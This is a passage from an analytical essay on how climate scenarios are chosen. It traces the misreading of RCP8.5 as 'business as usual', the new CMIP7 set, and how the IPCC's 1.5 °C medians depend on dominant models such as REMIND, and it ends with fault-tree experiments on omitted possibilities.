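Each marker comes from a different model, so comparing two scenarios still partly means comparing two models, as it did with the RCPs. The scenarios are also unevenly spaced. Three of the seven end within 0.2 °C of one another, although they differ more around mid-century. The designers included these three low scenarios because governments have agreed to pursue temperature goals in that range.

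The designers also chose the storyline for the High scenario for its usefulness. A rich world that burns a lot of fossil fuel and a divided world of rival regions gave similar emissions in the models. The designers preferred the divided world because adapting to climate change would be harder there, which makes it more interesting to people who study impacts. A reader who sees only the marker scenario might conclude that high emissions go with rivalry between regions, even though the rich world could produce them too.

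The largest change is that the set no longer contains a future without climate policy. The Medium scenario is now the benchmark for new policies. Comparing a new policy with it measures only what that policy adds to the policies of 2025, and the set doesn't show what the 2025 policies have achieved.

The top of the range has also come down. Hausfather estimates that the highest scenarios in the three previous generations of climate modelling all led to 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the highest emissions in the last of those generations implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also think it is too late to avoid passing 1.5 °C, so all the new scenarios pass it, at least temporarily.

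"Plausible" here means having a non-negligible likelihood, which Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective judgement. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios because the methods for estimating probabilities depend on choices that many other researchers don't share. They expect people to find the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than the others, since both are near the limits of what is plausible, but they leave any closer estimate to later research. SRES treated all its scenarios as equally valid, so this is a small move towards Schneider's position.

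The designers extended each scenario to 2500 and are less strict about the period after 2100. The extended High scenario may involve burning more fossil fuel than proven and probable reserves contain, but they kept it to see how the climate responds to extremes.

The most important omission from the seven scenarios is damage from climate change itself. In the High scenario the world warms by more than 3 °C, but the economy grows as if it hadn't warmed. The designers left the damage out because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice, and because integrated assessment models can represent only part of it. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the High scenario is therefore plausible only if one assumes that warming does no harm. The scenarios also leave out attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which a separate project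 covers, and the storyline of growing inequality, one of the five SSPs. The designers accept that the real future may fall outside their range.

### Who does the choosing

Pielke, an American political scientist, argues that too few people control these choices. He estimates that perhaps two hundred people at about fifteen institutions develop the scenarios, with the work concentrated at IIASA and at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Sixteen of the 29 people who created a dataset of illustrative CMIP7 scenarios work at one of the two. Pielke also found that 21 of the 64 people behind the design paper and the dataset had helped write at least one of the papers that founded the RCPs and SSPs. The overlap is greater among the project's three co-chairs, two of whom had helped write founding papers for both sets of scenarios.

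These figures show continuity, but two-thirds of the 64 had written none of the founding papers. Pielke's complaint is about governance, and he says he alleges no wrongdoing. Official advisory committees in the United States must publish a charter and have a balanced membership, and experts who advise the European Food Safety Authority must declare their interests every year. Pielke could find no equivalent rules for the group that selects the climate scenarios.

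He also writes, wrongly, that the public could not comment on the proposed scenarios. Anyone could comment on the draft of May 2024 and again during the journal's review, and Van Vuuren and colleagues report that both rounds of review before submission brought in many comments. Experts and governments also reviewed SRES. His other points are still valid, because inviting comments on a proposal doesn't determine who writes it or who decides which comments to accept.

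Others object to where the modellers come from. Teams in the global North submitted a large majority of the scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Pielke quotes an analysis of 556 of those scenarios by Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), researchers in India. In all 556, income per person in regions with 60 per cent of the world's population, including South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, is still below the global average in 2050. The IPCC's reviewers made much the same complaint about IS92 in 1994. Pielke counts 36 institutions behind the CMIP7 scenarios, including 15 in Europe, six in the United States, two in India, two in Africa and one in China.

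Van Vuuren and colleagues answer that their scenarios exist to drive climate models, which respond to global emissions and land use and hardly at all to how income is shared between countries. Researchers can pair the same climate results with a fairer world, and the designers urge them to. This defends the climate results better than the scenarios themselves, since the history of IS92a suggests that many users will adopt the marker unchanged, including its assumptions about who grows rich. The modellers' other versions of each scenario are meant to go into a database, where critics could check whether a different marker would have changed much, but the database wouldn't include futures that none of the models produced.

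## RCP8.5: a high-end scenario used as the expected future

In the 1990s many researchers treated IS92a, one of six scenarios, as the future the world was heading for. Two decades later many did the same with RCP8.5, one of four. The second mistake was larger, because RCP8.5 had the highest emissions in its set, while IS92a was near the middle of its own. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3 °C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, Carbon Brief).

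### A return to coal

Modellers at IIASA built RCP8.5 by updating a revised version of the SRES A2 storyline. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a divided world whose population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Income per person grows slowly, to about $20,000, and the gap between rich and poor countries barely narrows. Countries trade little energy or technology and rely on domestic fuels. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, half the historical rate, so total energy demand almost triples.

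The model calculates the cheapest energy system that meets this demand, and the assumptions favour fossil fuels. Each doubling of renewable capacity cuts its cost by less than 10 per cent. Conventional oil becomes scarce, and fuel made from coal partly replaces it. Coal use grows almost tenfold by 2100, and yearly greenhouse gas emissions triple. Critics usually cite a fivefold increase, probably because they count from a later year, when coal use was already much higher.

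This looked less strange in 2011 than it does now. McSweeney and colleagues point out that carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly 50 per cent over the previous decade. The alternatives were still expensive in most countries.

The designers wanted a scenario near the top of the published range. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of existing scenarios without climate policy, so roughly nine in ten of those led to lower forcing. This percentile doesn't measure how likely RCP8.5 was, because forcing would be too high across the whole pool of scenarios if most modellers expected too much coal.

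Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, argue that modellers based their outlooks for coal on estimates of all the coal in the ground, and that this error had distorted energy scenarios since the 1970s. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, traces the same assumption through five generations of IPCC assessments. The models behind those assessments treated coal as the backstop, the fuel that takes over when others run short, while estimates of recoverable coal reserves fell by two-thirds in three decades. If these critics are right, RCP8.5 was more extreme than its percentile suggested, and a more careful choice from the same pool of scenarios would have solved only part of the problem.

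### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy. The designers had chosen an even number of pathways so that none would be the obvious middle one, but anyone who wanted a no-policy pathway had only this extreme one to use. Many no-policy scenarios outside the set reached about the same forcing as RCP6, although the model run behind RCP6 included climate policy.

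RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for a researcher who wanted to show what climate policy could prevent and needed results from detailed climate models. Richard Moss and colleagues, who described the new scenario process in *Nature* in 2010, had warned against using it as the reference for the other three RCPs, since the four rested on different assumptions. The SSPs were meant to supply a proper range of no-policy futures soon afterwards, but they came out in 2017, about five years late (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*).

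The label came from the modellers themselves. In their conclusions, Riahi and colleagues call RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario" compared with the rest of the literature. Energy modellers can use "business as usual" for any of the many possible futures without new climate policy, but most other readers take it to mean the one future that will happen if people carry on as they are. Readers remembered "business as usual" but not "high-emission". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer in that paragraph.

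Hausfather says that hundreds of papers published after the IPCC's 2013 report called RCP8.5 "business as usual". He blames poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Glen Peters, a research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told him that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers on either side understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed.

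The choice of pathways, the label and the habits of users all contributed, and IS92a helps to separate their effects. Its users had five other scenarios without new climate policy, so people apparently tend to settle on a single expected future even when they have a choice. The selection of the RCPs made that future an extreme one. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs, told Hausfather that many combinations of assumptions lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre. If the set had included a no-policy pathway at that level, users would probably have adopted it, and their error would have been smaller.

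The label's effect is the hardest to isolate, because users encountered the label and the gap in the set of pathways at the same time. It probably helped spread the misreading more than it caused it, since a climate scientist looking for a world without climate policy would have ended up with RCP8.5 whatever it was called. But because of the label, later readers who had never compared the four pathways could mistake a worst case for a forecast.

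### Research papers and government decisions

It is much harder to show that a particular policy rested on this misreading. Pielke (2026) notes in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* that adaptation planners, economists, regulators and litigators all use climate scenarios. But not every use of RCP8.5 is a misuse. An engineer who checks whether a sea wall would survive RCP8.5 is running a stress test, and the worst likely result is a wall that costs too much. But an economist who treats RCP8.5 as the world without climate policy will overstate what any policy achieves.

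The most prominent complaint about official use of RCP8.5 is President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which lists the scenario among its examples of agencies using science in a "highly misleading manner". Another example cites a specific decision, a federal opinion on right whales that a court overturned because the agency had sought out the worst case, but the order names no rule or plan that used RCP8.5. It says that agencies used the scenario to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming scenario, which is roughly the use its designers intended.

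The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, makes the stronger claim that agencies relied on RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry. To support that claim, someone would have to redo the analysis behind a particular rule using a lower-emissions scenario and check whether the rule was still justified.

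### The case for a high-end scenario

In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop treating RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They objected to how people described the scenario, and much of the case for using it is compatible with their view.

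One argument for using RCP8.5 is that the more the world warms in a simulation, the more easily researchers can separate the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variability. This holds whether or not the emissions are likely. Researchers can also use high-end scenarios to study risks that appear only at high levels of warming. And because RCP8.5 resembled the top scenarios of earlier generations, they could compare results across decades.

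A second argument is that lower emissions might still produce the same climate, because warming can release more carbon dioxide and methane from soils and permafrost. The standard RCP experiments left out much of this effect because they fixed concentrations in advance. Hausfather reports that when researchers instead ran models with the emissions behind RCP8.5, carbon dioxide in 2100 was on average 44 parts per million higher and the forcing was 8.75 watts per square metre. The added forcing is small, a tenth of the gap between RCP6 and RCP8.5. Permafrost and other processes that those models represented poorly could increase it further.

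Other defenders said that RCP8.5 still matched the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. Yearly emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s. Since then their growth has flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney and colleagues. A match with the cumulative total is also weak evidence about 2100, because all four pathways start from the same history and differ most late in the century.

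Estimates of the scenario's likelihood also differed widely. In 2019 Hausfather cited a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 per cent chance among possible futures without climate policy. He also cited a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35 per cent. Even the higher figure makes RCP8.5 less likely than not. These arguments support running a high-end scenario in climate models, but they don't justify treating it as the expected future.

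### Retirement

SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, has the same forcing level but different social and economic assumptions. Its population peaks around 2050 and then declines, and its economy grows very fast on fossil fuels. Its carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are about 20 per cent higher than those of RCP8.5. Only one of the five SSP storylines could produce emissions that high, and the middle-of-the-road storyline reached a forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre. Unlike the RCPs, the SSP set also included a no-policy scenario near the middle of the range, SSP3-7.0, so users had an alternative.

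In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues declared the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 implausible and left them out of the CMIP7 set. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are about 126 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 55 billion in the new High scenario. The designers also dropped forcing levels from the scenario names, so the highest is now called High. Hausfather notes that they warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely scenario. Plain names and warnings address the problem with the label, but many users of IS92a ignored a similar warning.

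Climate scientists disagree about whether the retirement of RCP8.5 reflects progress or corrects an old mistake. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but that the world has since made it implausible by curbing emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, think that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but that a doubling was possible and is now much less so.

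Hausfather and colleagues also estimate how much of the drop in projected warming reflects real progress. A provisional version of the Medium scenario, in which today's policies continue, leads to about 2.8 °C of warming in 2100, roughly 1.7 °C less than RCP8.5. But RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome, so they compare Medium with the average no-policy scenario in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, which gives about 3.5 °C. On that comparison, policy and cheaper technology have lowered projected warming by about 0.7 °C. The other 1 °C comes from using an extreme scenario as the starting point. An analyst who still used RCP8.5 as the baseline would estimate more than twice as much progress.

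The figure of 0.7 °C is only a rough guide, because nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy. The average also depends on which scenarios modellers submitted. Hausfather and colleagues expect it to slightly understate what modellers would have assumed in 2011, since some of the later scenarios already included cheaper clean energy. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows governments' policies, lowered its projection for current policies from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, a somewhat larger fall.

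### The political reaction

Opponents of US climate policy attacked RCP8.5 for years before it was retired. *Project 2025*, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5, from the first day of that term.

The executive order of May 2025 also requires employees of all agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, and lets them rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. The first requirement resembles what Stephen Schneider asked of the IPCC in 2001. The second limits which scenarios agencies can use, but its terms are loose. The main climate scenarios come without probabilities, so someone in the agency has to decide what counts as highly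 unlikely, and "otherwise pertinent" could cover almost anything. A senior appointee, who may be a political one, oversees the process for judging alleged violations. The rule could stop an agency from presenting a worst case as the expected one, but it could also discourage the stress tests for which such scenarios are useful.

On 16 May 2026, a month after the CMIP7 paper came out, Trump wrote on his social network that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections, RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The Associated Press (2026) judged that the post distorted the science, and McSweeney and colleagues listed its errors on 19 May. The IPCC, which Trump presumably meant, neither created nor retired RCP8.5, and had published nothing calling any scenario wrong. It did have some part in the scenario's history, since it had asked researchers for a new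 set of scenarios. RCP8.5 was also never a forecast. Several right-leaning outlets repeated the claim that the scenario was the IPCC's own.

*Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026), published by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, described the change as a regularly scheduled revision that partly reflects the move away from fossil fuels. Trump returned to the subject after the failed climate talks late in the year, claiming that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) found that this had not happened and that he was most likely distorting the same revision again.

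The posts repeat the mistake researchers made when they called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which was to treat a high-end scenario as a prediction. Trump added that the prediction had failed, and this was easier to believe because many people had already heard RCP8.5 described as where the world was heading.

### The quarrel over the new High scenario

Within weeks of the CMIP7 data release in September 2026, the argument had moved to the new top scenario, High. Pielke accepted its coal use in 2100, 1.5 times today's level, as extreme but plausible. He objected to its assumptions about carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of energy. Carbon intensity has fallen by about 0.4 per cent a year since 1900. In the High scenario it keeps falling at that rate until 2050 and then stops, which leaves it 27 per cent higher in 2100 than if the long-term trend had continued. Pielke asked the designers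 to justify this and noted that they had published no formal analysis of plausibility.

The request is fair. A trend that has lasted more than a century is good evidence against expecting such a stall, but weaker evidence against including one in a scenario where governments roll back their climate policies and emissions are meant to be as high as plausible.

On 22 September the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather wrote in the *New York Times* that the high-end warming sometimes described as a worst case "remains very much on the table". They gave current policies a 25 per cent chance of leading to more than 4 °C of warming by 2150. Pielke (2026) replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* that this was a way of smuggling RCP8.5 back in. Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are about the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100. Pielke pointed out that the High scenario's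 designers had not used energy models for the years after 2100 and did not offer those years as a plausible future. He also objected to the word "forecasts" for results that depend on a scenario and came from Hausfather's own calculations.

Pielke is right about the word and about the years after 2100. But he misreports the article as giving a 75 per cent chance of 3 °C this century, when the passage he quotes gives about even odds by 2100 and 75 per cent by 2150. Hausfather also argues on physical grounds, without relying on RCP8.5, that the world keeps warming as long as carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero.

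Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. In the provisional version of Medium, Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of 4 °C or more by 2100 at about 2 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent the newspaper article gives for 2150. The article introduces 4 to 5 °C as warming "this century" and then gives the odds for 2150, so a hurried reader could easily think the 25 per cent applies to 2100.

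## The IPCC's mitigation database: from thousands of pathways to a handful

Besides the few scenarios that drive climate models, the IPCC uses a much larger collection to assess how the world could cut its emissions. Its 2022 mitigation report, part of the sixth assessment, drew on a database at IIASA. Modelling teams could submit any scenario that came from a formal quantitative model and was supported by a publication. They submitted 3,131, of which 2,266 were global, according to the IPCC. Policy-makers saw this pool reduced to seven illustrative pathways and a set of medians for measures such as how far emissions fall by 2030.

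### Vetting the pathways

The IPCC first checked each global scenario against the recent past, using eight criteria. A scenario failed if, for example, its carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry were more than 20 per cent above or below the 2019 figure, or its solar and wind power was more than 50 per cent above or below the 2020 figure. It had to pass every test for which it reported data. More scenarios failed the solar and wind test (377) than any other, and 1,686 passed overall. The failures included scenarios from an earlier IPCC report, and in some of these the world began drastic emissions cuts in 2015.

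These tests check whether scenarios get the present right, not whether their projections are plausible. The IPCC also looked at a few later values and found 183 scenarios that capture at least 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy in 2030, eight times the maximum it allowed for 2020. It flagged these to the report's authors but didn't exclude them for that reason.

Next, the IPCC kept only scenarios that run to 2100 and report the main greenhouse gases, because it needed both to estimate warming with a simple climate model. This step removed another 484 scenarios and left 1,202. A single comparison of carbon-pricing policies, in which most models stop at 2030, accounted for 305 of those removed. The step also removed the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* roadmap, because its model stops at 2050.

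The IPCC then sorted the 1,202 scenarios into eight classes by warming. The strictest class contains the 97 "1.5 °C scenarios". Each has more than a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C in 2100, and exceeds that level only slightly, if at all, before then.

Vetting also changed the balance between models, though nothing suggests anyone intended it. Before vetting, 160 scenarios met the temperature test for the strictest class, and 51 of them (32 per cent) came from REMIND, a model developed in Potsdam. Of the 97 that passed vetting, 41 (42 per cent) came from REMIND. The number from AIM, a Japanese model, fell from 18 to 4.

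### Seven pathways picked by storyline

To choose the illustrative pathways, the IPCC started with themes from its assessment, such as the ambition of climate policy, the timing of emissions cuts and the choice of technologies. It wrote a storyline for each pathway, then searched the database for a scenario to represent it, using tighter vetting margins and favoring a variety of models.

Two of the seven pathways have higher emissions. One continues the policies of about 2018, and the other follows governments' pledges for 2030 and then moderate action. The other five limit warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C, each in a different way: gradually stronger policy, large-scale carbon removal, renewable energy, low energy demand, and a broad shift towards sustainable development. The carbon-removal pathway is meant to show warming returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 after a large overshoot, but it gets there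 only shortly after 2100, so by the IPCC's own definitions it belongs in a 2 °C class.

Choosing pathways by storyline protects unusual strategies. The low-demand pathway was the only scenario submitted from its study. It is one of 97 scenarios when the IPCC takes a median for 1.5 °C, but one of five in the set that illustrates deep cuts. As with the Finnish scenarios, though, an outsider couldn't reproduce the selection.

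### Leaving out one model at a time

Anyone with the database can recompute the medians, which makes them look more objective, but they give every scenario equal weight, and some teams submitted far more scenarios than others. Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, measured the effect of this imbalance. The 1,202 scenarios come from 13 of the more than 50 models for which teams submitted scenarios. Four of the 13 (REMIND, MESSAGE, IMAGE and WITCH) produced two-thirds of the 1,202, and a single study, ENGAGE, contributed almost half.

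Sognnaes and Peters ran a leave-one-out test on 27 findings about 1.5 °C scenarios from the report's summary for policy-makers. They recomputed the findings with each model removed in turn, and then with each study removed in turn. The table gives some of their results with REMIND removed and, separately, with every model given the same total weight. The percentages are cuts from 2019 levels.

| Finding | Reported median, 1.5 °C | Without REMIND | Equal weight per model | Reported median, 2 °C |
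|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, 2030 | 43% | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| Coal, 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gas, 2050 | 43% | 29% | 33% | 16% |
| Year of net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | After 2100 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

Sognnaes and Peters judge the size of a shift by dividing it by the gap between the reported medians for 1.5 °C and 2 °C. For coal the ratio is about 100 per cent, so removing one model changes the coal median about as much as weakening the target from 1.5 °C to 2 °C would. For greenhouse gases in 2030 it is 29 per cent. They also test whether each reported median is closer to one model's own median or to the median of all the other models combined. For 16 of the 27 findings, the reported median is closer to REMIND's than to that of the other models.

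The shifts go in this direction because REMIND's 1.5 °C pathways typically cut emissions more slowly at first and faster later than the other models' pathways, and use less coal and gas but more oil. Without them, the median cut in oil by 2050 rises from 61 to 72 per cent.

The net-zero year is the most fragile of these findings. It moves to 2086 without MESSAGE and to 2084 without ENGAGE. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gases this century, and the median is the 49th, so if two of those 50 had fallen short, the IPCC would have had to report "after 2100". ENGAGE matters so much here because it ran many of its scenarios in two versions, as Sognnaes and Peters explain in their supplement. One version lets carbon dioxide emissions go below zero and the other doesn't. Scenarios that don't allow this never reach net-zero greenhouse gases, because some methane and other gases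 remain. The median therefore falls between two groups of scenarios designed to answer different questions.

Some findings change little when any one model or study is removed. Emissions still peak around 2020, and carbon dioxide emissions still reach net zero in about the early 2050s. But comparisons between classes of scenarios can mislead in the same way as the medians. REMIND dominates the 1.5 °C class, and MESSAGE dominates the class that returns to 1.5 °C after a large overshoot, so a reader who compares the two classes to learn what overshoot involves is partly comparing two models.

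### How 43 per cent became a target

In November 2022, governments wrote the 43 per cent cut by 2030 into the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, the main text agreed at the UN climate conference in Egypt. Without REMIND, the figure would have been 50 per cent, with median emissions in 2030 of 28 billion tonnes instead of 31 billion.

The test shows that the original figure isn't accurate to the nearest percentage point, although the summary reports it that way. But 50 per cent isn't necessarily right either, because leaving out REMIND discards more than two-fifths of the evidence, and weighting the models equally gives 45 per cent, which is close to the original. There is also no evidence that governments would have promised or done more if the plan had used 50 per cent.

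A median is also an odd basis for a target. All 97 scenarios meet the 1.5 °C criteria, but about half cut emissions by less than 43 per cent by 2030, usually making up for it with faster cuts afterwards. A government that treats 43 per cent as either the minimum required or enough has misread it.

The IPCC acknowledges much of this in its annex on scenarios, which states that some models and topics are over-represented and that readers shouldn't interpret the spread of results as likelihoods. The annex also notes that only models in which cutting emissions is cheap reach the lowest temperatures. A model that can't reach 1.5 °C contributes nothing to the 1.5 °C median, so the costs look lower than they would if every model were counted. The IPCC used no formal method to correct these biases, citing conceptual limitations.

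### Carbon removal and unequal regions

In the median 1.5 °C scenario, the world removes 215 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it emits between the year of net zero and 2100, equal to nearly five years of emissions at the 2019 rate. Critics argue that this reliance on removal comes from the way the models work. Integrated assessment models typically calculate the cheapest route to a target after discounting future costs. At 5 per cent a year, €300 spent removing a tonne in fifty years counts as only €26 today. If a model allows emissions to exceed the carbon budget now and be compensated for later, its results will therefore tend to include this. Critics add that the models describe technologies in more detail than changes in how people live, so they rely on removal where a real society might use less energy.

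The modellers reply that they have since tested the alternatives. ENGAGE ran nine models in which net carbon dioxide emissions could not fall below zero, keeping total emissions the same as in the unrestricted versions. The low-demand pathway, which avoids removal technologies altogether, comes from the established MESSAGE family of models. So the reliance on removal seems to have come more from the scenarios people chose to run than from the limits of the models. But ENGAGE's restriction still allows a scenario to remove a great deal of carbon dioxide, as long as it emits at least as much.

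The critics still have a point about the medians. Excluding the ENGAGE scenarios raises the median net removal from 215 to 253 billion tonnes, and excluding the REMIND scenarios lowers it to 188 billion. The median partly reflects how many scenarios each team ran, so it can't be read simply as the amount of removal that the climate goal requires.

The dispute over equity is similar. The low incomes in poor regions that Kanitkar and her colleagues criticised are largely set before a model runs, because modellers usually take population and economic growth from the shared storylines. They can choose other assumptions, as in the IPCC's sustainable-development pathway, which comes from REMIND and assumes falling inequality. A common defence of least-cost pathways is that they show where emissions can fall most cheaply and leave open who should pay. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about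 the cost of the cuts, but not to a complaint about incomes, which modellers chose as inputs.

Who does the modelling may matter too. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate this kind of research, and that the IPCC's summaries for policy-makers over-represent it. They also found that the field's influence declined in the sixth assessment. They suggest that climate negotiators may have missed solutions that other people would have proposed. That is plausible, but counting authors can't show which solutions were missed.

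### Weighting the scenarios

One remedy is to keep the medians but stop counting every scenario equally. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives each scenario a weight of *R* × *Q* / *D*. *R* is the scenario's relevance to the question and *Q* is its quality, such as how well it matches recent history. Both range from 0 to 1. *D* measures how much the scenario duplicates others. It starts at 1, and every other scenario in the collection adds to it, by almost 1 for a near-copy and almost nothing for a very different scenario. Two identical scenarios with no other close neighbours each have a *D* of 2, so together they count as one.

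The IPCC's vetting is a crude version of the same method. It treats each scenario's quality as either 0 or 1 and doesn't correct for duplicates. When Beath and colleagues corrected for duplicates, the median year in which the 1.5 °C scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088. The correction also reduced the dominance of the largest models, but by only 8 to 9 per cent on a standard index of concentration.

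Other reasonable weights give different dates. Sognnaes and Peters get 2085 when they weight every study equally, but a date after 2100 when they weight every model equally. Pollsters can correct an unbalanced sample because they know the make-up of the population it should represent, but nobody knows this for possible pathways, or even whether the population should include pathways that no one has modelled.

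The choice of variables also affects the weights. In Beath and colleagues' main analysis, the IPCC's low-demand pathway is among the ten 1.5 °C scenarios with the lowest diversity weights, even though they expect weighting to favour unconventional scenarios, including those with low energy demand. This is probably because the analysis gives no weight to consumers' energy use, which sets the pathway apart. They dropped that variable and several others to avoid counting correlated variables twice.

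Beath and colleagues warn that interested parties could choose weights to suit a preferred story, and they want analysts to publish and justify the weights they use. Weighting also can't fill gaps in the pool of pathways.

### Fewer statistics, and a better database

Sognnaes and Peters want the IPCC to rely less on summary statistics, report the full range of results, and explain how these depend on the model and the question behind each study. They would call a finding robust if it differs more between climate targets than between models. Some important findings would probably meet this test. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* (2023), an analysis of the same database, found broad agreement on falling emissions and on less fossil energy in transport and buildings, but large differences in the energy mix that replaces it.

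But negotiators want a single number, and readers given only a range might well pick whichever end suited them. Printing the leave-one-out results next to each median would be an easy compromise. A line such as "43 per cent, or 50 without the largest contributor" would keep the number and show how much it depends on that contributor.

A third approach is to improve the pool of scenarios itself. Peters, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *AR6 scenarios database*, argue that the way the database is currently run favours particular models. They propose that researchers identify policy-relevant gaps in knowledge and fill them with planned comparisons, in which many models run the same scenarios. Each comparison's design would be open and peer-reviewed, and the data would be public from the day of submission.

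Some of this is happening for the seventh assessment. The IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development* (2026), from the relevant chapter's writing team, says the IPCC won't rely on a single scenario database this time. It invites teams to use community databases, such as the one run by the Scenario Compass Initiative. In its *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, the initiative promises to release scenarios once the research behind them is published. Outsiders couldn't use the sixth assessment's database until that assessment's report came out. The initiative also accepts scenarios that stop as early as 2040, flags unsuitable ones instead of deleting them, and particularly asks for work on equity and overshoot.

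Submission is still voluntary, so a well-funded team can supply far more scenarios than a small one. Planned comparisons don't automatically solve this. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (2025) points out that existing ones aren't open to every team, and names staff and money as the main obstacles to opening them up.

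## Experiments on omitted, regrouped and reworded possibilities

Anyone can calculate how much removing the REMIND model from the IPCC's database changes the medians, but finding out how much an omission changes what a reader believes requires an experiment. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, and the best known concerns a car that won't start.

### The missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers draw them for nuclear reactors and waste stores, where accidents are too rare to supply statistics. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car, with six groups of causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. They then tested how people responded to the tree with half of the groups missing, an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

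Some students saw the full tree and others a pruned one. The researchers told all of them that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked them to divide 100 starting failures among the branches. Any cause without a branch belonged under "all other problems", so students with a pruned tree should have raised that figure by whatever the missing branches would have received. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table gives the average percentages, with the number of people in brackets.

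| Cause | Students, full tree (93) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 41 | 48 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Starting system | 20 | Not shown | 11 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14 | Not shown | 25 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5 | Not shown | 3 | Not shown |
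| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | – | 47 | – | 44 |

The students' figure for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it didn't quite double. Most of the missing share went to the three groups still on the page, so the battery seemed a much more common cause. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 23 per cent, when the correct figure was 61.

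The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which slightly understates this difference. But there were so few mechanics that the difference could be chance, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

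A second study repeated the result. People who saw a pruned tree again misjudged the parts of the risk, and they also gave a lower estimate of the overall risk that a car would fail to start. They noticed little of what was missing, since removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete they judged it to be.

This is close to a pure case of selection, because the remaining branches kept their wording. It also bears on Milgrom's model, in which the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. The students were warned that the list was incomplete and had a labelled place to put the rest, but they still allowed far too little for it. The council with its three river floods has no such warning and no labelled place for what was left out.

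### How the possibilities are divided

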